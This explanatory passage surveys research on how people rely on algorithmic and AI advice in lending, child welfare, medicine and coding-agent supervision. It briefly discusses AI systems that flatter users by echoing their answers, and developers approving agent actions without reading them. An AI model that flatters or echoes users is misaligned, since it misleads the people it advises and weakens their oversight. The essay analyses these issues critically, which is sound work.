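The officers contributed more when they recorded soft information and less when they had a reason to be lenient. An officer who is behind on approvals has an incentive to accept weak applicants, and the lender added to this pressure by showing everyone's progress on a large screen. Remoteness also matters because officers visit remote areas less and are therefore less likely to catch a customer officer who exaggerates an applicant's strengths.

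Chen and colleagues treat two of the features, loans from other lenders and requests for documents, as signs of algorithm aversion. Some officers did distrust the AI, and one told the researchers that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". But a borrower with several loans is also hard to assess, and an officer may misjudge the case because she can't keep track of as many figures as the AI can. Asking for a bank statement might be a sensible check, and the link between document requests and lower profit became statistically unclear when the researchers analysed all the features together.

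In July 2024, the lender began evaluating officers on how many of their loans defaulted as well as how many they approved. Notes about family support and business prospects then predicted a larger contribution than before, and shared origins and remote areas did less damage. But losses grew on borrowers with several loans and on decisions officers made when they were behind their colleagues. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended on loan quality. The lender also separated its loan approval and sales departments at about this time, so the new policy may not be the only cause.

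### What approved loans leave out

China's privacy rules bar the lender from keeping information about applicants it rejects, so the study covers only loans that an officer approved. Chen and colleagues argue that this matters little because, according to the lender, officers rarely reject anyone the AI would accept, and when both would reject an applicant, the officer doesn't change the outcome.

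Yet soft information may be worth most in those rare refusals, and the data include neither the correct ones nor the mistaken ones. If an officer senses that an applicant is lying and saves the lender CNY 160,000, that is about as much as the lender earns on a dozen average loans. If she wrongly refuses a sound business, the lender loses the profit and the applicant doesn't get the money.

The data also can't show how selective the officers were with applicants the AI had rejected. They approved about 11,000 such loans in the sample. The same profits would be much better evidence of skill if the officers had considered 50,000 of these applications and approved fewer than one in four than if they had considered 12,000 and approved nearly all of them.

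### Disagreeing at the right time

An officer who disagrees with a good model will usually be wrong, so she needs a way to recognise the exceptions. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) looked for one in a field experiment on loan applications. They varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, although the size of the gain differed between the four conditions.

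In an interview with ASU News for *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu describes how the researchers showed some evaluators the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. This hardly changed how often the evaluators disagreed with it, but they made better choices about when to disagree. The article introduces this as evidence that officers decide better when someone encourages them to question the AI, although the researchers did not urge anyone to be sceptical.

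Wang and colleagues found that noticing contradictions among the algorithm's reasons led loan officers to disagree with it and made them more likely to be right when they did. In a hypothetical case, a model might recommend rejecting a shopkeeper and list both a low income and a large monthly surplus among its main factors. An officer doesn't need to know how the model works to notice the contradiction, and she can ask the shopkeeper about it. Other differences between how people and the algorithm judged applications also led to disagreement, but they did not improve the results.

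The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small number of corrections. Disagreeing with it too often made decisions worse. According to Lu, the corrections mainly reduced wrongful rejections, without a significant rise in loans to people who later defaulted. He calls the decisions fairer in this sense, which is different from treating different groups equally. ASU News reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so they can't be compared with the 13% in Costello's experiment.

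In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang ran an experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Its evaluators did best when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and the machine's explanations, and this combination also reduced gender bias. This may be because evaluators need to compare an explanation with what they know about the applicant to tell whether the model's reasons fit.

Explanations can also make staff worse at improving on the algorithm. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a field experiment at a public employment agency in a European country, where counsellors help unemployed people find work or training. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors saw an algorithm's risk assessment of each newly registered person, then kept it or replaced it with their own. Some also saw the six features that contributed most to the assessment. The paper argues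 that explanations can introduce human biases and make people surer of some options than of others, however accurate the algorithm is. For example, a counsellor who already believes that employers won't hire people over 50 may become more certain when she sees age among the six features, even if it contributed little.

### Why the machine did better with car loans

In *Rise of the Machines* (2025), Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams used a randomised design to compare car loans underwritten by people with those underwritten by a machine. (Underwriting means deciding whether to lend and on what terms.) The machine's loans performed better. Scienaptic, which sells lending software and so has an interest in the result, says they made 10.2% more profit.

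Chen and colleagues cite two reasons from that study. Human underwriters had an incentive to price loans too low, because a cheaper offer is more likely to win the customer. They were also worse at handling complicated applications with a lot of recorded information. Liu (2022), whom Chen and colleagues also cite, found that a machine-learning model also outperformed loan officers at a small-business lender in China. The officers used fewer of the recorded facts and gave too much weight to the most striking ones.

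This is consistent with the experiments in which people added value. Jansen's team compared people with a machine, whereas Costello's lenders and Wang's evaluators could see the machine's recommendation. A person who is worse than a model on average can still improve its results if she changes only the decisions it gets wrong, but limiting herself to those is hard.

Across these settings, an override is more likely to help when the officer knows something relevant that isn't in the model's data. Costello's lenders gained most on the companies with the fewest public records, and Chen's officers did worst on borrowers with several loans, where the AI's data already included much of the relevant information. The officer's total knowledge matters less, because a veteran who has memorised a borrower's accounts may have nothing to add if the model already uses them.

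Extra knowledge about an applicant can still lead to worse decisions if the officer has a reason to misuse it. In Zhejiang, officers made some of their worst decisions about applicants from their own home province, even though they might well have understood those applicants better. The car-loan underwriters wanted to win the customer, and the officers who had fallen behind wanted to catch up. A bank that wants to benefit from soft information therefore has to consider what it pays its officers for as well as what they know.

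How often officers override the algorithm is weak evidence of whether they do it well, as with the judges in the city Angelova studied. It would be more informative to check whether an officer's stated reason concerns the particular applicant, and whether the model already had that information. The Zhejiang lender could check this because it made officers write down their reasons.

Banks may have reasons besides accuracy to keep their loan officers. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to test whether customers benefit when a human is involved.

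### When staff saw the wrong score

In lending studies, researchers have to infer when the model was wrong. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made such errors much easier to see. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, staff decide whether to send an investigator. A tool uses records about the family to give staff a score from 1 to 20, which estimates the risk of events such as the child's later removal from home.

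For a time, the fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw the wrong score for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been. They found that staff were more likely to override the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Staff had not been following the tool blindly, contrary to what studies of automation bias might lead one to expect.

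The staff were well placed to catch the tool's errors because they had heard the caller's account and could look up much of the family's history themselves. If the tool missed an earlier report about a child, a call worker might find it in the file. She would have been much less likely to notice an error in the file itself, because she and the tool would have made the same mistake. The researchers also judged the displayed scores against corrected scores, which are still only estimates of what will happen to a child.

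The result fits the findings on lending. Staff caught errors when they had their own access to relevant facts, and here they also had to justify an override to someone else. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment could see the mammogram themselves but had far more trouble resisting wrong advice, perhaps because it is harder to be sure about a faint shadow than about whether a report is in the file.

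### When a credit score counts as a decision

In Europe, how much a loan officer relies on a score can also determine which law applies. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case (C-634/21) about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency about the data behind the score, but SCHUFA described its scoring method only in general terms and withheld the details.

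EU data protection law generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. There are exceptions, for example when the person has explicitly consented, but even then the person can usually ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision to refuse the loan.

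The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. Without this rule, an applicant could be left unprotected, because the agency could say that it made no decision, while the bank could say that a person had made the decision and that it didn't know how the agency calculated the score.

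The same score can therefore be an automated decision at one bank and not at another. The agency's calculation probably counts as a decision if loan officers refuse nearly everyone below a cut-off, but it may be only one piece of evidence if they interview applicants and often lend to people with low scores. The EU AI Act has separate rules on human oversight, but the test under the SCHUFA ruling is what officers actually do, not how the bank describes their role.

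That behaviour is hard to prove from records, because officers who refuse applicants with low scores might have reached the same conclusion without the score, as the judge in Dane County often did. To find out how much its officers rely on a score, a bank would have to hide it from them in some cases and compare their decisions with and without it.

The ruling set no percentage above which reliance counts as strong. A bank that wanted to avoid a finding of strong reliance could encourage its officers to override the algorithm more often, which would help it legally even if most of the extra overrides were wrong.

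## How does the way an AI presents its answer change reliance?

A credit score is just a number, and a loan officer has to decide how much to rely on it. A language model's answer usually comes with other cues, such as a confident or hesitant tone, reasons, links to sources, or agreement with what the user already thinks. Any of these can make people follow advice more often whether or not it is right, though some may also help people tell right advice from wrong.

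A rise in accuracy doesn't show which of the two has happened. If an AI is right nine times in ten, anything that makes people follow it more will probably make them more accurate, even if they are no better at spotting its wrong answers.

### How sure the answer sounds

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure its confidence. On a question with four options, a model might give option C a probability of 46% and each of the others less. It would then answer C, perhaps with a fluent explanation, without showing the user the 46%. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the model's confidence with readers' confidence in its answers.

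Their 301 participants rated how likely it was that an AI had answered each of 40 questions correctly. The researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who always tells them apart. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, so they did not get most of the information about errors that the probabilities contained.

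For other participants, the researchers lengthened, shortened or removed the explanations. People were more confident in the answer when the explanation was long, typically 64 to 115 words, than when it was short, and least confident when they saw a single sentence with no reasons. But readers of the long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.54 compared with 0.57 for the single sentence.

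The simplest remedy would be to show the user a confidence figure, but the figure has to reflect the model's accuracy. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models, like people, are on average more confident than their accuracy justifies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, their confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model.

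Confidence scores from different AI systems are also hard to compare. In the quiz tournament, Gor and colleagues found that when humans and AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to decide which answer was right was little better than chance. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI suggested carbon with 93% confidence, and another suggested nitrogen, the correct answer, with 87%. The team had already said nitrogen and kept it, but would have lost the points by switching to the answer with the higher score.

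Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested whether a more accurate confidence figure would help people rely on an AI appropriately. Lay people judged whether each of 15 skin images showed cancer, first alone and then with the prediction of an AI that was right on 12 of them. One group saw no confidence figure, another saw the AI's raw figure, and a third saw a figure calibrated to match how often the AI was right on similar images. Calibration alone made no significant difference to how people relied on the AI. But when the researchers expressed the calibrated figure as a frequency (nine cases out of ten, for example, instead of 90%), people adjusted their reliance better and held on less to their first answers.

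### When the answer expresses doubt

Language models usually express uncertainty to users in words rather than numbers. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such wording reduces over-reliance in a preregistered experiment with 404 participants. Those who saw expressions of uncertainty relied less on wrong answers to medical questions and gave more accurate answers themselves, particularly when the AI's wording was in the first person.

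A hedge can lower reliance on right answers too, so its value depends on where it appears. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with a puzzle that a person and an AI solve together. The person sees the finished pattern and the AI sees the 24 pieces, so the person must describe each piece she wants. If she asks for the pink spiral and there are two, the AI may place the wrong one, and she can't see the board. The paper describes Kim's experiment as finding no gain in accuracy, although Kim's own paper, *I'm Not Sure, But*, reports one.

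The researchers showed 210 people recorded moves from this puzzle and asked whether the AI had chosen the right piece and what they would do next. With the AI's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell them from right ones. Other participants saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about wrong moves. They accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but 74% of the right ones.

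These hedges helped people tell right from wrong, but the researchers had placed them on moves they already knew were wrong. A real system has to estimate which moves are wrong. The model's own uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying errors, and when Poelitz and colleagues used it to place the hedges, the hedges could do more harm than good.

For example, suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and hedges 20 of the 100. A doctor accepts every unhedged answer and rejects half of the hedged ones. If 16 of the hedges fall on wrong answers and 4 on right ones, she rejects 8 wrong answers and 2 right ones. If the hedges fall at random, 4 will be on wrong answers and 16 on right ones, so she rejects 2 wrong answers and 8 right ones. She responds to the hedges the same way in both cases. A developer can easily make a model hedge more often, but this will mostly increase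 under-reliance unless the hedges fall mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

Models may have better information about their own accuracy than their raw probabilities suggest. In the puzzle, those probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%, but only 53% of the moves were right. When the researchers asked a model to state how likely each candidate piece was, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 44 percentage points to 15. But the models rarely asked for clarification. GPT-4.1 did so after 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 after 16.7%.

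Marking doubt in more detail doesn't necessarily help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks on individual words or word fragments, marks on relations within the answer, and a single mark for the whole answer. Marks on words made people agree with the AI more often overall. Marks on relations did not, but people who saw them clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They may have taken the marks as a sign that the answer had already been checked.

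Even from a well-placed hedge, people learn only that an answer may be wrong, and they may not have a better one. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an AI whose wording matched its hidden confidence by keeping only the judgements where the two happened to agree. Readers' confidence then followed the AI's accuracy more closely, but their own answers did not become more accurate. Few participants in these experiments knew the subjects, and when they departed from the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. A doctor who reads the same hedge, by contrast, can examine the patient again or order a test.

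### Explanations

An explanation gives the reader something to examine, so it might solve this problem. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They asked 623 lay people to decide whether each of 12 skin images showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Everyone judged each image both with and without an AI's prediction, which was right for 10 of the 12 images.

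One group saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence. A second also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, and a third saw similar images with the same diagnosis. The fourth read an explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how much the AI changed each group's accuracy.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
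| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

(DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives some of these figures as percentages, but they are percentage points. From a starting accuracy of 70%, a fall of 21.1 points leaves 49%, whereas a fall of 21.1% would leave 55%.)

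Formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. This would be expected if the explanations simply made people follow the AI more. The language model wrote reasons to fit whatever the AI predicted, so even wrong predictions came with supporting arguments. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation included the mole's asymmetry as a reason. Lay readers also followed correct predictions more when they came with a written explanation, even one that dermatologists had rated as poor.

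The written explanations still produced the largest overall gain. Compared with the bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the explanations would raise average accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time. Participants also relied too little on the AI, since they averaged 75.8% with its help and would have scored 83.3% by always following it. But an AI that does well overall may be right less than 58% of the time for a rare condition or an unusual group of patients, and persuasive explanations would then lower accuracy.

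The extra harm from written explanations is uncertain because each person saw only two wrong predictions. After statistical adjustment, the estimate was 4.8 points, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 9.3. The instructions to GPT-4V may also have encouraged a confident tone, so a more cautious explanation might have done less harm.

### Why physicians seemed to resist

Xu and colleagues gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the skin disease in each image instead of choosing between two options. Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with the prediction. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's view that the difference arises because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an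 opinion.

That may be true, but the physicians also had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, or roughly 380 in total. If the physicians would have diagnosed 11.5% of those cases correctly on their own, the wrong predictions could have turned only about 44 correct diagnoses into incorrect ones. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one followed bad advice, but her accuracy didn't change.

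The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This supports the idea that expertise protects people from over-relying on AI, though the measure was imperfect. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. A participant who ignored the AI would also be called deferential if those were the only cases she could diagnose herself.

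Physicians improved by 25.8 points with the bare prediction and by 17.7 points with written explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. The written explanations also made physicians' confidence match their accuracy much better than it did without AI, even when the AI was wrong. A physician who knows which of her diagnoses are likely to be wrong can send those patients to a specialist.

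*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, says that the effect of fluent explanations fades "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training. The order of events also seems to matter, because the share of physicians whom the researchers classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's prediction and written explanation before making any judgement than when they judged first.

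Specialists may gain more from explanations in their own terms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations too. But individual results varied, as 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

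An explanation generally helps people reject wrong advice when it makes checking the answer easier than working it out from scratch. Otherwise, busy readers tend either to accept the answer or to ignore it.

Suppose an AI is wrong on 1 answer in 20, and each mistake that gets through costs a doctor an hour of extra work. A check that catches every mistake saves her 3 minutes per answer on average. If the only way to check is to spend 10 minutes solving the problem herself, it isn't worth her time. If the explanation points to the line in the patient's file that settles the question, and reading it takes a minute, the check is worth making. (When a mistake could kill a patient, even a slow check is worthwhile, but she may still skip it at the end of a long shift.)

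The periodic-table question in the quiz tournament was easy to check. The AI that suggested carbon had explained its method correctly but done the arithmetic wrong. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so anyone who read the explanation could see that the midpoint was 7 (nitrogen), not 6 (carbon). Explanations of skin images can rarely be checked this way. If the AI points to an irregular border, the reader has to judge whether the border is irregular, which is much of what made the diagnosis difficult.

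Other results fit the rule. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Similarly, the loan officers in Wang's experiment were more often right to disagree with the algorithm when they noticed contradictions among its reasons. Noticing a contradiction doesn't require expertise, but looking for contradictions won't catch a wrong explanation that is consistent.

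Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players trusted quotations and superficial similarity to the question, whereas the AI was more likely to be correct when its reasoning was coherent and it had interpreted the question correctly. Quotations can therefore persuade people who don't check the answer, even though they can make checking easier.

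### Citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines what doctors do with cited sources. The system it studied, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook for passages relevant to a question. If the results are insufficient, it rewrites the search and tries again, for up to three rounds in total. A language model then answers from the ten best passages and lists the ones it used.

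In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. After rating whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, they kept or changed their own.

After using CORA, the 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy improved for 37 physicians and fell for only one. Some of this gain may have come from thinking about each question twice, because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. The study also used only questions for which CORA had found enough material, 45.5% of the original set, so more of its answers would have weak sources in a clinic.

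The physicians' behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer. The table covers the decisions where either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. Its first two rows correspond to relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

| | A passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
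| CORA wrong: physician kept her right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| Right advice rejected | 28 | 33 |
| Right answers given up for wrong advice | 15 | 2 |

When a passage seemed to support CORA's advice, physicians adopted much more of its right advice, but their resistance to its wrong advice fell from 92% to 34.8%. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the dangerous citations are those that are on the right topic but don't establish the answer. For example, a passage about the right disease and the right drug can look like proof even if it doesn't show whether this patient should take the drug.

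The figures for wrong advice come from only 23 decisions with apparent support and 25 without, so a single decision moves either percentage by about 4 points. The plausible range for resistance is 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The study also can't show that citations caused the difference. The researchers recorded what each physician thought of the passages after she had seen CORA's answer, rather than assigning good and bad citations at random. A physician may have rated the passages more generously because she already found the answer convincing. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, only match the topic, or contradict them.

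It was often sensible to follow CORA when its answer appeared to be supported. For questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer, compared with 65.8% when most did not. The table also shows that under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. Physicians rejected right advice 61 times and gave up right answers for wrong advice 17 times. They gave up another six right answers on questions where CORA had agreed with them. CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher on these questions by always following it.

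Citations therefore gave these physicians useful information, but made the remaining errors harder to resist. This is compatible with *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI provided sources. A source can expose a wrong answer if the reader sees that it doesn't support the claim. Chanda's physicians resisted almost every wrong answer in that situation, but they had to rate every passage and the researchers had highlighted the relevant sentences, whereas a doctor in a clinic may only notice that there is a citation.

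### Agreement with the user

Agreement between a doctor and an AI can be good evidence that their answer is right. Suppose the doctor is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and an AI that judges independently is right 80% of the time. They are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. When they agree, the chance that their answer is right is therefore 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 90%.

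If the AI repeats whatever the user thinks, its agreement is no evidence that she is right, and the chance that she is stays at 70%. If it copies her answer half of the time and judges independently the other half, its agreement raises that chance to about 78%. She can't tell from a single answer whether the AI copied her or judged independently, so an AI that flatters its users makes even its honest agreement less informative.

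In the puzzle that Poelitz and colleagues studied, the AI sometimes repeated the person's vague description of a piece. The repetition sounds like confirmation, even though the AI may have identified the wrong piece. A more precise description from the AI would give the person a chance to notice the error.

When an AI agrees with people's mistake, it also makes them less likely to accept a correction. This happened in the quiz tournament when one of a team's two AIs repeated the humans' wrong answer. Strong teams were especially prone to this, which Gor and colleagues attribute to overconfidence in their first judgements. The AI could have this effect without flattering anyone, just by making the same mistake as the team.

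People don't always prefer an adviser that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people to choose among three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. A questionnaire had measured each person's values. One adviser recommended the choice those values favoured and gave reasons that matched them. Another recommended the same choice for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite choice.

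The third adviser was the most popular, with 40% of the choices, 8.3 percentage points more than the one that matched both the person's values and the favoured choice. When participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the fully matching one, although none was a consistent favourite. Participants rejected all three more often as the AI's role grew, from 12% of choices when it would only give advice to 38% when it would act on their behalf.

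These preferences are only indirect evidence about flattery. The researchers inferred from the questionnaire which choice each person would favour, so some people may have agreed with the adviser that was supposed to oppose them. The dilemmas also had no right answer, so the study could not test whether people who pick agreeable advisers make worse decisions. An adviser that appeals to someone's values while recommending against the choice they favour may make them reconsider, or may just be better at persuading them.

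## Does experience correct over-reliance or deepen it?

Most experiments on explanations and citations lasted a single session, which gave participants little chance to learn where the AI went wrong. A doctor or loan officer who uses the same system for years might learn which cases it gets wrong and check those more carefully, or might stop checking because it has so often been right.

### What a person would need to learn from

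To learn when advice is wrong, people have to find out how their cases ended while they still remember why they decided as they did. They also have to be able to tell that the advice was at fault, and see enough errors to notice a pattern. Few professional jobs meet all these conditions. A loan officer learns months later that a borrower has stopped paying, and may not know whether the score was wrong or the borrower was unlucky. A radiologist who agrees with an AI that a scan is clear may never hear that another hospital found a tumour two years later.

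Good systems are especially hard to learn from because they rarely err. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1 case in 100, and its user finds out the outcome in 1 case in 10. If wrong answers are no easier to discover than right ones, she will see an error about once in 1,000 cases:

1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

At 20 cases a day, she would see one error every 50 working days on average. She has a 37% chance of seeing none in her first 1,000 cases. If the AI were wrong twice as often, that chance would still be 14%. Even with an error rate of 3 in 100, about one user in 20 would see no errors in their first 1,000 cases.

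This is only the overall error rate, and she needs to know which cases to worry about. If the errors were spread evenly over ten kinds of case, she would see an error in any given kind about once every 10,000 cases, or every two years. When she sees one, she may overreact, as Dietvorst's volunteers did when they lost confidence in the better forecaster.

### When the evidence is in plain view

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians much better feedback than this. Across two online experiments, 223 physicians imagined treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with an unproven drug. Each saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

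The AI's labels did not predict whether the drug would help a patient. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Right answer |
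|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Working drug: judged effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Useless drug: judged effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians' choices helped hide the AI's error. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others. The second group would do worse only because the physicians gave fewer of them the drug, but anyone who simply counted recoveries would conclude that the labels were right. To see the error, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups.

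Sixty patients is also a fairly small sample. A physician who treated 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other could easily see recovery rates 15 points apart by chance, so if she believed the labels at the start, she had only weak evidence against them. Chance is a much poorer explanation for the second experiment, where physicians gave a useless drug an average rating of 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients. They left only six or seven of those 30 patients untreated, so they had little to compare the recoveries with. Vinas and colleagues call this a causal illusion, in which people overestimate a treatment's effect because both treatment and recovery are common.

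After the first experiment, the physicians gave the AI's classification an average reliability rating of 3.65 out of 5. Neither these ratings nor the physicians' general attitudes to AI predicted how often they gave the drug.

The experiments cannot show that physicians believed the labels because they came from an AI, since no group received the same labels from a human. In an earlier study by the same team, lay people made the same mistakes with labels that the researchers had not attributed to an AI. In practice, doctors also know a patient's history, and they usually have good reason to trust a tested classification over their impressions of 60 patients. The researchers did not tell participants whether this system had been tested, so many may have assumed that it had. Still, these physicians received immediate feedback on every patient, and most did not learn from it. People sometimes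 have to act against advice and compare the results to find out that it is wrong, and those who follow the advice have few cases to compare.

### Why people check less over time

A long run of good advice gives a person a reason to check less, and because she then catches fewer errors, the advice looks even better. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in every 1,000 cases. In her first year using it, a doctor catches 8 of every 10 errors. By her third year she checks less and catches only 2 of every 10. The AI now appears to her to err a quarter as often, although its accuracy has not changed.

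This is complacency, which Parasuraman and Manzey found in experts as well as novices. But checking less can be a sensible use of attention. Suppose a hospital replaces an AI that is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases with one that is wrong in 10. A doctor who caught 80% of the old system's errors missed 20. If she catches only 20% of the new system's, she misses 8. Her patients are safer even though she checks less, and she has more time for the rest of her work.

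The danger is that the system may get worse without anyone telling her. If a fault raised the new system's errors back to 100, she would let 80 through, four times as many as with the old system. Because she rarely checks, she would also be slow to notice. A drop in checking alone therefore doesn't show over-reliance. Whether she relies on the system too much also depends on how much harm a missed error does, what she does with the time she saves, and whether anyone else would notice a decline in the system's accuracy.

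### Approving what an agent does

Software developers who supervise AI agents face the same choice many times an hour. Agents carry out a series of actions, such as editing files and running commands, instead of giving a single recommendation. A developer can approve each action or let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that coding agents had become reliable on some jobs that take a person about 30 minutes, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. Longer tasks usually involve more actions, and so more requests for approval.

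Suppose a developer has to approve 200 of an agent's actions during a task she could do herself in 30 minutes. If she spends 10 seconds on each request, reviewing them takes 33 minutes, so she would have finished sooner without the agent. She will probably start approving requests without reading them, which is reasonable for an edit she can undo with one command but reckless for a command that deletes customers' data.

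An employer cannot tell from her approval rate which of these she is doing. If the agent never proposes anything harmful, a careful developer and a careless one will both approve everything. A developer who stops approving individual actions as she gains experience may have stopped supervising, or she may have learned to follow the task as a whole and interrupt the agent when it goes wrong. To tell the difference, the employer would need to know how many harmful actions she stopped and how many harmless ones she blocked, much as a hospital needs to look separately at right and wrong advice.

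She also has to understand the work well enough to recognise a harmful action, and using AI can hinder that understanding. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů* describes an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who mostly left the work to AI had particular difficulty. Another Centrum.cz article, *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, reports that 52 developers took part and that those who worked without AI scored 17 percentage points higher on a test of understanding. Developers who asked the AI follow-up questions and requested explanations did better than those who simply adopted its code. The participants were learning something new, so the results are weak evidence about whether experts lose skills they already have.

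### Do experts lose their skills?

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that, in late 2021, introduced an AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days but not others. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in roughly the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after.

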